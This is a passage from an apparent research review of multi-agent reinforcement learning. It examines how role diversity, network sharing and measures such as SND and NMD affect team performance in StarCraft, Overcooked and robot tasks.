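*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* mentions role diversity only as related work, but it uses a very similar measure, the symmetrised KL divergence averaged over pairs of agents. Unlike role diversity, this measure compares actions at single moments and considers only actions available to both agents, which avoids infinite distances between living and dead units. Its values in SMACv2 are between about 1.0 and 1.2, far below any that Hu and colleagues report for separate actions in StarCraft.

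Because the difference is so large, a numerical cut-off for action diversity would mean little outside one implementation. The treatment of unavailable actions may not explain all of the difference, since the battles and algorithms also differ.

The evidence supports the general idea behind the sharing rule more than its details. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, compared several ways of sharing networks on three benchmarks, with five seeds each. A fully shared network outperformed separate ones in SMACv2 and in a grid foraging task, but separate networks did better in the robot tasks of Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

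Kim and colleagues attribute this to how similar the agents' best behaviours are. Foragers go to nearby food together and StarCraft units fire at the nearest enemy, but the agents controlling a robot's front and hind legs need different movements. This explanation agrees with the rule, but they did not measure action diversity. The robot tasks also differ from the others in having continuous actions, a full view of the state and a different learning algorithm, and any of these differences could affect whether sharing works.

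A better test would change the diversity while holding the rest of the task fixed. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for the related question of whether one policy should handle every phase of a task. In one experiment, a pendulum has to reach a different target angle in each phase. Moving the targets further apart made the shared policy go from outperforming separate policies to underperforming them. In another experiment, adding phases made the shared policy worse, while a separate policy for each phase did as well as before. Giving the shared network more layers or more units did not close the gap.

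These experiments provide cleaner evidence that differences in required behaviour can make sharing fail. But the finding may not carry over fully to teams, because phases follow one another, whereas teammates act at the same time and affect each other's results. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that could help extend the finding to teams. It adds an individual part to a shared policy and scales that part to hold the team's diversity at a chosen value.

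Some recent methods take repeated measurements during training instead of making a single choice before it. In *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu (a different Hu), Pu and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to KL-based role distances as Bettini and colleagues do, and train a network to represent each agent's decisions in a form that is easier to compare. Their algorithm uses the resulting distances to adjust which agents share a network during training. They report that it outperforms other ways of sharing in both MPE and StarCraft.

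*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* follows the same approach with a broader distance that also covers differences in the agents' abilities and goals. Both methods support the idea that measured differences can guide sharing, but they don't support any particular value of role diversity, because they use their own scales and compare pairs of agents. Comparing pairs may be the change that matters most in practice. A team average can only guide a choice between sharing for everyone and sharing for no one, while pairwise distances can show that three marines should share a network and a medivac should have its own.

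## Does a role belong to the unit, the task or the learned behaviour?

A medivac can heal and a marine can't, regardless of training, so an engineer could give the medivac its own network from the start. But if the team is three identical stalkers, the engineer can't tell from the units themselves which one will become the decoy.

Researchers disagree about where roles come from. If roles follow from the units' abilities or the layout of the task, engineers can assign them before training. If roles emerge during learning, a team has no roles to measure until it is trained, and training the same team differently might produce different roles.

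Hu and colleagues lean towards the view that a role belongs to the learned behaviour. They found that teams of identical units can have high action-based diversity and that mixed teams can have low diversity, and concluded that it is "hard to define the role before identifying an adequate policy". *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes nearly the opposite view, treating differences in how agents relate to their environment as the cause of differences between their policies.

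### Sorting agents before training

Christianos and colleagues' selective parameter sharing groups agents using data from their random play, so it directly tests whether roles exist before learning. One network turns each agent's identity number into a short code. A second network predicts observations and rewards, and the code is its only information about the agent's identity, so the code has to capture whatever makes that agent's experience different. K-means then sorts the codes into groups.

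The groups matched the agents' true types in every environment tested. They matched even when the type was a colour that no agent could observe, because agents of different colours earned rewards for different things. In a warehouse with 16 robots of two types, the robots scored 32.3 with one network per group, 21.3 with a single shared network that received each robot's identity number, and 0.3 with a separate network for each robot.

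The result was less clear on StarCraft's MMM2 map, where the groups again matched the three unit types. Selective sharing scored 179 and a shared network with identity numbers scored 168, a difference well within the variation between runs. Separate networks did worst, at 72. Knowing the unit types therefore added little to what a shared network could learn from identity numbers.

Hu and colleagues applied the same grouping to ten StarCraft battles. It gave every unit in the mixed armies its own network. It put the three stalkers of 3s_vs_4z in one group, although they gained 4.5 points with separate networks and only 1.2 with a shared one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method follows the units' initial attributes and misses identical units that take on different functions during training. Christianos and colleagues had noted this limitation and suggested repeating the grouping with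 trained policies, but left that for later work.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the separate networks did poorly in that battle. Against five zealots, the same three stalkers did slightly better with a shared network, though the difference is small enough to be chance. A rule based only on unit types would mean using the same kind of network in both battles, so if both differences are real, the rule must be wrong for one of them.

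In eight of the ten battles, the grouping meant either full sharing or no sharing. This was the better option in six of them, and in one of the other two the difference was only 0.2 points. The after-the-fact cut-off of 15 on measured action diversity would have given the better option in seven of the eight. Measuring a trained team had no clear advantage here over sorting the units beforehand.

The other two battles are more surprising, because the method split four identical marines into two pairs. In 4m_vs_4z, the pairs gained 11.7 points, much more than a shared network (8.4) and slightly less than separate networks (12.7). In 4m_vs_3z, the three options were within 0.2 points of one another.

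The marines' groups may reflect their starting positions, which are a property of the map. Christianos and colleagues noticed that units of the same type received different codes on MMM2, and attributed this to their different starting positions. A random division into pairs might have helped just as much, but nobody tested one.

*Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also casts doubt on a simple link between roles and unit types. Selective sharing beat full sharing in 5m_vs_6m, where all agents are marines. It did either no better or worse in three other battles, including MMM2, which has three unit types.

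### Kitchens that call for specialists

Removing differences between units helps show what the task contributes. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of equally capable agents in Overcooked-AI, a grid-world game about cooking and serving soup. Each agent can make whole soups alone, or the two can specialise, for example with one filling the pot and the other serving.

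Their prediction rests on how much faster the work would go if both agents did all of it in parallel:

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the work that goes into step $i$. For two agents, $s_i$ is 2 if both can do the step at once and 1 if a bottleneck, such as a single pot or a narrow passage, prevents this. Suppose cooking is half the work and there is one pot. With no other bottlenecks, $S$ is $1/(0.5+0.25)$, or about 1.33. A second pot raises $S$ to 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect more specialisation when $S$ is low, because a second generalist would spend much of its time waiting.

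They measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent took each of seven high-level actions, such as picking up an onion or serving soup. This action-based role distance ranges from 0, when agents have identical mixes of actions, to 1, when they have no actions in common.

Across 3,200 kitchens, the correlation between $S$ and specialisation was −0.49. A classifier based on $S$ told specialist pairs from generalist ones with 74% accuracy, but 75% of the pairs were specialists, so always guessing "specialist" would have been about as accurate.

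A second experiment fixed every kitchen at five by five squares. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 91%, with only 58% of pairs specialising. The accuracy figure is rough, because the reported precision scores are consistent with a test set of 11 cases. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a layout can create a division of labour between identical agents.

Layout was not the only cause, because agents also specialised more in larger kitchens after accounting for bottlenecks. In a third experiment, specialisation increased with the number of possible states even when the grid stayed the same size. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialists have less to learn, so training produces specialists even where two generalists would in theory be faster. If so, some roles arise because generalist behaviour is harder to learn, rather than because the task requires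 them.

A kitchen's layout also can't determine which of two identical agents becomes the cook. At most, an engineer can use it to predict how different the agents will be. That may be enough to decide whether two agents should share a network, but in a larger team the engineer also has to know which agents should share one.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a case where the training method determined whether roles appeared. Seven language-model agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights and chose from a menu of options. Without any role labels, three agents became eaters, with about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved.

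In a comparison method, the agents had nearly equal apple counts. According to the paper, the menu explains the difference, because training can more easily push each agent towards its own set of choices when agents pick from a menu than when they write out map coordinates. Both methods used the same game, so the game alone did not determine the roles.

### Five ways for agents to differ

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* separates properties of the agents and their environment from properties of their policies. It defines five kinds of difference between agents, each corresponding to one function in the formal model of the task. Two agents differ in a given kind if their versions of that function give different outputs for at least one input, or have different sets of possible inputs or outputs.

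In the case study, four agents in two groups of two have to reach landmarks on a plane. The table shows how each kind appeared in the study and which of Hu and colleagues' three roles is closest to it.

| Kind | What differs | Difference in the case study | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What agents observe in the same state | Inputs arrive in different orders | Trajectory-based |
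| Response transition | How the world changes the agent | Different top speeds | None |
| Effect transition | How the agent changes the world | One group repels nearby objects, the other attracts them | Contribution-based, loosely |
| Objective | What earns a reward | Different landmarks | None |
| Policy | What agents do after the same observation | Develops during training | Action-based |

None of these matches is exact. Two agents on the same spot have complete observation overlap, but they still differ in the observation sense if their inputs are ordered differently. Policy distance, like SND, compares agents on the same observations, whereas an action-based role also reflects where each agent was.

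The contribution-based role fits worst, because none of the five functions is a value. A medivac and a marine have different effects on the world, but how much each effect is worth depends on the battle. Two robots can also be identical in all five functions while one starts beside the only goal, and removing that one may reduce the team's performance far more than removing the other.

Conversely, differences in objective do not correspond to any of the three roles, because Hu and colleagues study teams with one shared reward. A difference in top speed does not correspond to any of them either, although it may lead to different paths or contributions.

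For differences in response transition, the general distance formula from the discussion of theory becomes

$$d_{ij}^{\mathcal T}=\int\!\!\int D\big[\mathcal T^i(\cdot|s,\mathbf u),\,\mathcal T^j(\cdot|s,\mathbf u)\big]\,p(s,\mathbf u)\,d\mathbf u\,ds$$

where $\mathcal T^i$ gives agent $i$'s own next state after the joint action $\mathbf u$ in state $s$. Taken literally, this counts too much as a difference. Two identical marines standing five steps apart will also be in different places a moment later, so their functions differ. The definition for observations has the same problem when each agent's view is centred on itself.

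A combined measure, the meta-transition distance, avoids most of this by comparing agents on their own states and actions. A network learns to predict an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its identity, current state and action. To do this, it represents each agent's situation as a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers. The distance between two agents is the Wasserstein distance between these distributions, averaged over data from training. However, identical agents no longer get a distance of exactly zero.

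In the case study, the combined distance was much smaller within groups than between them, and the distance between groups grew as the designers added more kinds of difference. One version combined different observations with different objectives, and another included all four environmental differences. The distances were also consistent whether a team shared one network or used separate ones, and they revealed the groups sooner than policy distances did.

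This supports the idea that some roles exist independently of training. But the designers built the groups into the environment, so the test could not show whether the measure also captures roles that emerge through learning.

### The same army in an easy and a hard battle

The paper uses the combined distance in HetDPS, a method that regroups agents during training. At regular intervals, HetDPS calculates the distance between every pair of agents and clusters them with affinity propagation, which doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance. It then matches the new groups to the old ones by their shared members, so each group keeps the most suitable existing network. If a group splits, the new group gets a copy of a network. If groups merge, HetDPS combines their networks, for example by averaging the weights.

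HetDPS beat or roughly matched the best alternative on every task, using the same settings throughout. It trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing. On tasks where agents must find landmarks of their own colour, the groups closely matched the colours, and the reward was almost the same whether HetDPS regrouped the agents every 20 updates or every 2,000. The interval therefore needs little tuning, but this isn't evidence that regrouping helps, because the agents' colours never change.

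In the StarCraft results, the measured groups often did not match the unit types on 3s5z and MMM, but they matched closely on the harder maps 3s5z_vs_3s6z and MMM2. The learning side has the same army on each harder map as on its easier counterpart, and only the opposition is stronger, so unit types alone can't explain the difference.

The paper suggests that hard battles require units to use their special abilities, while learning similar behaviour can be more efficient in easy ones. On MMM, agents moved towards similar policies. This explanation is plausible, but a medivac heals and a marine shoots on both maps, so by the paper's own definitions they differ on both. If the measured groups don't reflect this difference on MMM, the measure must depend on something besides the units' abilities.

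This is probably because the distance averages over situations from training. If the team wins easily and its medivac rarely heals anyone, the data contain little evidence of how a medivac differs from other units. Errors in the learned representation could have a similar effect. The paper shows the distances as coloured grids without a numerical score for how well they match the unit types, so it is hard to judge how consistent the pattern is.

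This dependence on training data also complicates the claim that environmental differences cause policy differences. HetDPS found differences between identical units in four more StarCraft battles, and the paper attributes them to interaction with the environment. But the units' policies determine those interactions. A stalker that has learned to lead zealots away will collect different data than its teammates do, so the resulting distance would be partly an effect of its policy.

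Christianos and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it uses data from random play. The two methods make nearly the same predictions, so one of the main differences between them is when the data are collected. Early data are better for finding differences in ability, while later data can also reveal jobs that agents have learned.

### Roles that the designer names

A designer can also tell the agents their roles. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tested this in SMACv2 with teams of one marine, one marauder and one medivac. The agents' inputs included the role labels Strike, Vanguard and Support. The agents trained with MAPPO, and 80% of the reward was individual. The table shows average win rates over five seeds.

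| Network | Role labels | Policies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | One per role | 0.794 |
| Attention without the self-attention stage | Yes | One per role | 0.656 |
| Full attention | No | One shared | 0.654 |
| Plain | Yes | One per role | 0.480 |
| Plain | No | One per role | 0.464 |

The attention network first uses self-attention to process the information about each teammate in light of the others. It then gives each teammate a weight that depends on both agents' labels. The plain network takes the same information as one long list.

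Adding labels to the plain network raised the win rate by only 1.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. But each role had its own network in both conditions. The medivac's network controls only medivacs, so a "Support" label adds no information. Labels matter more when different units share a network. In *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, letting agents with a shared network observe their own unit type raised the win rate by 15 points under a team reward.

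Removing the labels from the attention network reduced its win rate by 14 points, but that comparison also replaced three policies with one. Hong therefore describes 14 points as an upper limit on the effect of the labels. The limit holds only if sharing a policy did not raise the win rate. The shared policy learned from three times as much data per parameter, which may have offset some of the loss, so the true effect could be larger. Training separate attention networks without labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

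The largest gap, 31 points, is between the attention and plain networks when both had labels. Up to about a third of this gap may come from how the plain network handles empty slots in its input. The rest suggests that how a network uses information about its teammates matters more than whether that information includes a role name.

Hong also checked whether the agents paid attention to one another as their role names would suggest, with Strike predicted to attend more to Support than to Vanguard. With three seeds, Strike attended more to Vanguard. With five, it attended more to Support in four runs, and Hong attributed the earlier finding to the small number of seeds. A second finding from three seeds also did not replicate.

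The corrected result is still modest, with Strike giving Support an average weight of 0.527 and Vanguard 0.473. If each run were a coin toss, at least four of five would favour Support 19% of the time. Support also came out ahead in four of five runs with nine units a side, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't make the preference stronger.

Removing the self-attention stage reversed the preference. Strike then gave Vanguard a weight of 0.751, and Vanguard ranked first in four of five runs. The units, their labels and the battle were the same, so the network's design affected which teammate an agent relied on, even with roles named in advance.

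## Does making agents more different improve the team?

Some researchers think training should push agents to behave differently. Agents that share a network can easily settle on the same job, and in Jiang and Lu's maze, three of four agents crowded into one room. EOI, CDS, R3DM and CIA therefore reward agents for being distinguishable by their observations, paths, roles or credit.

Others argue that differences between agents help only when the team's reward requires them, and otherwise increase the data needed and make coordination harder. Separate networks can't pool their experience, and they take longer to learn the same behavior when every agent should do the same thing. In Bettini and colleagues' navigation task, for example, shared and separate networks earned the same reward when all agents had the same goal, but the shared network needed much less training time.

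### Two robots and two rooms

To work out which rewards call for difference, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams that divide their effort among tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$, and each agent's efforts add up to at most 1. An inner function $T$ turns all the efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function $U$ turns the scores into the team's reward:

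$$R=U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it in the same way:

$$\Delta R=R_{\text{het}}-R_{\text{hom}}$$

It is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can also choose to behave identically.

Suppose two robots have to search two rooms. They can each split their time equally between the rooms, or they can take one room each. The table shows the two rooms' scores under three inner functions.

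| A room's score is | Both robots split their time | One room each |
|---|---|---|
| The larger effort | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| The mean effort | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The smaller effort | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

If the reward is the lower or the average of the two scores, the gain is 0.5 in the top row and zero in the others. In the top row, one thorough search is enough for each room, so the robots should separate. In the bottom row, a room needs both robots, so separating them would reduce the reward to zero. If the reward is the higher score, both robots can search the same room and earn 1, so the gain is zero in every row.

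The gain from specialising can be larger when each robot has to choose a single room. Suppose each room's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts there, and the team's reward is the lower of the two room scores. Identical robots leave one room unsearched and get 0, while specialists get 1. This assumes that identical robots always choose the same room. If each robot tossed a coin instead, they would end up in different rooms half the time and get 0.5 on average.

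More generally, the gain depends on whether a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents. Functions with this property are called Schur-convex, and those with the opposite property are called Schur-concave. If the score is the sum of squared efforts, one full effort gives 1 and two half efforts give 0.5. If it is the sum of the square roots of the efforts, one full effort gives 1 and two half efforts give 1.41.

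Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is always zero if the inner function is Schur-concave. If it is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every score, the gain is positive unless an identical team does best by putting all its effort into one task. For example, if efforts are squared and the reward is the sum of the scores, two robots earn 2 whether they work in the same room or in separate rooms, so the gain is zero. If the reward is instead the sum of the scores' square roots, two robots in one room earn 1.41 and two in separate rooms earn 2, so the gain is 0.59.

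The model also covers level-based foraging, a benchmark in which agents collect food on a grid. If a single agent can lift any item, agents that behave identically and gather on one square collect one item at a time, while agents that spread out can collect one each. Amir and colleagues conclude that diversity is often an advantage in this benchmark. This is compatible with Kim, Oh and Kim's finding that a shared network beat separate ones in grid foraging, because a shared network can still send agents to different squares. When the heterogeneity gain is positive, agents have a reason to do different things, but they don't necessarily need separate networks to do so.

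### The gain in trained teams

To test the theory, Amir and colleagues trained teams with shared networks and teams with separate networks on the same tasks, then subtracted the shared-network teams' reward from the separate-network teams' reward. Unlike the theoretical gain, this difference can be negative, because separate networks may fail to learn the best behaviour.

In a one-step game with two agents and two tasks, the measured gains were 0.504 and 0.496 where the theory predicts 0.5, and within 0.003 of zero elsewhere. The results were less clear-cut in two longer tasks. In goal capture, agents move towards two goals, and an agent's effort on each goal is its relative closeness to that goal. In tag, two chasers pursue two escapers, and a chaser's effort on an escaper is 1 once it has caught that escaper. The table gives the average gain over nine seeds, with rewards on a different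 scale in each task.

| Reward | Score | Goal capture | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | Larger effort | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| Mean score | Larger effort | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lower score | Mean effort | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| Higher score | Larger effort | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Higher score | Smaller effort | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The theory predicts a gain in the top two rows for goal capture and in the top three for tag, where effort is all or nothing. The results agree, though the 0.36 in tag has a standard deviation of 1.44 and could be due to chance. When the reward was the lower score, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each.

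The theory also held in a football drill where only part of the reward had this form. Separate networks gained 1.76 when the reward favoured sending one player to the ball and the other to the opponent, and about zero under two control rewards.

The negative values show that separate networks can do worse than a shared one when agents must coordinate. In a one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, the team earned the full reward of 1 only if all eight agents chose the same task. Separate networks scored 0.75 less than a shared one on average. Amir and colleagues report that more training removes this deficit, so the separate networks were learning more slowly, but training is also limited in practice.

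A further experiment weakens the case for separate networks, even in tasks where it helps for agents to behave differently. When agents in goal capture could sense their teammates, those with a shared network learned to head for different goals. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank and eventually disappeared.

These experiments increase a different kind of role difference in each task. In the one-step game, effort is the action itself, so the difference is action-based. In goal capture, effort depends on where agents are, so the difference is closest to trajectory-based. Captures in tag are closer to contributions. Amir and colleagues don't report any of Hu and colleagues' three role distances, so we don't know how much each one changed.

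### Wind that stops and returns

Supporters of diversity also expect it to help teams cope with disruption. Bettini and colleagues tested this with two robots that had to move north at 0.5 metres per second while staying one metre apart. One robot can shield the other from a headwind by moving in front. The wind started after 100 training iterations, stopped after 400 and returned after 600.

Before the wind started, robots with separate networks behaved almost identically, with an SND of at most 0.5. Once it started, their SND and reward rose as they learned the shielding formation. Robots with a shared network could not observe which of them was the shield and never learned the formation. When the wind stopped, both teams earned the same reward as at the beginning, but the robots with separate networks kept their formation and returned to the maximum reward as soon as the wind came back.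 The results are averaged over 11 seeds.

Bettini and colleagues call this latent resilience, since SND revealed a useful skill that the reward did not. The result is weaker evidence that difference itself makes a team resilient. The two robots differ physically, and a shared network might have learned the same formation if it had been given each robot's identity number. The team had also already learned to handle the disturbance before it returned.

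A task with two physically identical robots gives a fairer comparison. The robots carry an off-centre load through a gap, and they can do this with either a shared network or separate ones. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations after training, separate networks lost less reward than shared ones. This may be because a shared network has to infer from its observations which end of the load a robot is carrying, and noise makes that harder.

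In both tasks, separate networks let the robots act differently on the same observations. This is closest to action-based difference, but in the wind task the robots' paths changed too, because one moved in front. Bettini and colleagues also warn that specialists may be unable to swap jobs, so a team without backups can perform worse when one agent fails.

### Setting the level of diversity

Comparing shared and separate networks changes how agents learn as well as how different they become. Diversity Control, or DiCo, the method from *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offers a cleaner test because it sets the team's SND directly. In simplified notation, the formula in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) is

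$$\pi_i=\pi_{\text{shared}}+\frac{s^{*}}{s}\,\delta_i$$

Here $\pi_{\text{shared}}$ is the part of the policy that all agents share, and $\delta_i$ is agent $i$'s own part. The number $s$ is a running estimate of the SND of the individual parts, and $s^{*}$ is the target SND. If the individual parts have an SND of 0.5 and the target is 1, DiCo doubles them.

Bettini and colleagues applied DiCo to four agents in a rowboat, two on each side, that must turn the boat to a given heading. Forward pushes on opposite sides turn the boat in opposite directions, and no agent observes which side it is on. The best solution is for the two sides to push as hard as possible in opposite directions. Actions range from −1 to 1, so the actions of agents on opposite sides then differ by 2, while those of agents on the same side are identical. Four of the six pairs of agents are on opposite sides, so the ideal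 SND is $4\times2/6$, or 1.33.

Teams held at a diversity target of 1.33 earned the highest reward and learned fastest. Agents with unconstrained separate networks found a similar solution but took longer. Teams with targets of 0, 0.5 and 2 did worse, as did agents sharing a network with identity numbers. Each result comes from only three seeds.

Agents restricted to this range of actions can't reach an SND of 2, so the poor result at that target doesn't show that a team can be too diverse. If their actions have no randomness, the maximum is 1.33. The target of 2 can therefore apply only to the networks' raw outputs, before the limits on actions take effect. That maximum of 1.33 is also the best level of diversity in this task, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents can act more differently than the task requires.

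The ideal level of difference was also known in advance, which is rare. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* presents ADiCo, which adjusts DiCo's target during training using only the team's score. In six configurations of two tasks, ADiCo matched or outperformed both unconstrained training and the best fixed targets found by a search. This supports the view that the right amount of difference depends on the task. Both DiCo and ADiCo control action-based difference, which is how differently agents act when given the same observations.

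### Behaviour that changes with events

DiCo gives each agent its own permanent deviation from the shared policy. This is a poor fit for tasks where agents need to change jobs. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) instead ties changes of behaviour to events, such as a door opening or a sensor detecting a target.

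In their method, all agents share a policy network. At the start of an episode and after every event, a second network takes all the agents' observations as input and produces a small adjustment to the policy's last layer for each agent. The agents keep these adjustments until the next event. The method also holds diversity at a target level, much as DiCo does, but measures it with Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD), which compares the behaviours in use across 128 parallel games, regardless of which agent uses them.

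The distinction matters when agents swap behaviours during a game. If two agents swap halfway through, their average policies are the same, so SND calculated from those averages is zero, but NMD still detects the difference. SND calculated separately at each moment would too, so the problem is averaging over time, as it is with a long window for action-based roles.

The clearest demonstration is a task with three agents, a locked door and two pressure plates. One agent must hold down a plate while the others go through the door, and then one of them must hold down the second plate so the first agent can follow. Büchi and colleagues' method was the only one to solve the task. A version of the method that set behaviours only at the start left the last agent stuck behind the door.

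The method also completed at least 95% of episodes in four other tasks. Its advantage was largest in football, where it completed close to 100% of episodes and all four alternatives completed almost none. Diversity could explain these results, but they could also come from the network that assigns behaviours, which receives every agent's observations, or from the events, which people chose using knowledge of each task.

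Büchi and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time to separate the causes, in three tasks but not in football. The table shows median completion rates over five seeds, in percent.

| Version | Navigation | Dispersion | Reverse transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Behaviours set only at the start | 87.6 | 85.6 | 100.0 |
| SND in place of NMD | 84.9 | 89.6 | 99.6 |
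| No diversity control | 84.2 | 90.6 | 91.6 |

Diversity control added 7 to 12 points and made training more reliable. Without it, only three of the five runs succeeded in reverse transport, where agents push a package from the inside. But agents trained without it could still differ from one another, and Büchi and colleagues don't say whether they ended up more or less diverse than agents trained with it. The comparison therefore supports controlling diversity, but not necessarily increasing it.

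Varying the NMD target, which controls action-based difference as in DiCo, gives more direct evidence. Performance remained good for targets from about 0.1 to 10 in navigation and reverse transport, 0.5 to 1.8 in dispersion, and 0.2 to 1.0 in football. A team needs some difference between its agents, but within a fairly wide range, adding more has little effect on its success.

### Roles for unfamiliar teammates

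Agents that train only with one another may also need varied roles to work with strangers. Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, use a controller that sees the whole team and periodically assigns a role to each agent. Each agent then acts on its own observations and its role. Training adds two bonuses to the team's reward. One is larger when an agent's role depends more on information about its teammates. The other is larger when the roles differ more, and equals the determinant of a matrix $A$ with entries

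$$A_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the symmetrised KL divergence between the role distributions of agents $i$ and $j$. For two agents, the determinant is $1-e^{-2d}$. It is 0 when their roles are identical, 0.86 when $d$ is 1, and never more than 1. In a larger team, it drops to zero if any two agents have identical role distributions, no matter how different the others are. The bonus therefore discourages duplicates even when a task needs them.

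Matsuyama and colleagues trained teams of two to four agents to collect resources and defend a home from invaders. They then tested larger teams and teams in which built-in programs controlled some agents. The table shows average rewards over five seeds.

| Version | Training | Five agents, all CORD | Five agents, some unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORD | 138.5 | 183.4 | 139.2 |
| Without the two bonuses | 115.5 | 176.1 | 93.0 |
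| Random roles | 68.9 | 118.4 | 110.0 |

The bonuses helped most with unfamiliar teammates, where the best competing method scored 130.0. Random roles did badly in training but still beat learned roles without bonuses when some teammates were unfamiliar. This suggests that varied roles can keep agents from relying too heavily on familiar partners. But Matsuyama and colleagues removed both bonuses together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from making roles more different.

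In StarCraft, CORD had the highest win rate in 8 of 12 tests with new team sizes or unfamiliar teammates. In MMM battles with eight units of mixed types, it won 71%, compared with 62% for ALMA, the next best method. With eight marines, ALMA won 79% and CORD 66%. ALMA had only one subtask in these tests, so it did not divide the work by subtask. Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that CORD makes roles too diverse when all the units are the same, as would be expected from the determinant bonus.

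CORD increases the differences between agents' assigned roles. These roles are inputs to the agents' policies, and the differences between them are not one of Hu and colleagues' three measures. Different roles probably lead to different actions, but an agent could also learn to ignore its role.

### Changing one difference at a time

None of these experiments varies one kind of role difference while holding the other two fixed. The rowboat experiment comes closest. All four agents sit in the same boat and observe the same heading, so their paths and observations match at every level of SND. But their contributions change along with their actions. At an SND of zero, equal pushes on both sides cancel out, and removing one agent would let the boat turn, which could help or hurt the team. At an SND of 1.33, removing one agent takes away a quarter of the team's turning force.

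Actions and paths are harder to separate when the actions are movements. Büchi and colleagues changed the NMD target in the middle of an episode of their wind-flocking task. The agents moved further apart when the target rose and closer together when it fell. A better reward at a higher target could therefore come from wider spacing rather than from the difference in actions itself.

The effect of making agents' contributions more different is harder to isolate. In a fixed environment, once the experimenter has chosen a default to replace a missing agent, the agents' policies determine how much the team would lose without each of them. Training can therefore change these losses only by changing at least one agent's policy. An experimenter could change the agents' strength instead, as in the constructed case with two lanes, but that also changes how much reward the team can earn. The value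 gap and gradient credit can change while the agents' behaviour stays the same, but then the team's reward doesn't change either.

Comparing the effects of different paths with those of different actions is more feasible. In a task where agents must cover an area, one team could receive a bonus for low observation overlap and a penalty for differences between its agents' action mixes. Another could receive a bonus for different action mixes while a constraint keeps its observation overlap at the first team's starting level. Measuring all three kinds of difference throughout training would show whether each bonus changed only the kind it was meant to change.
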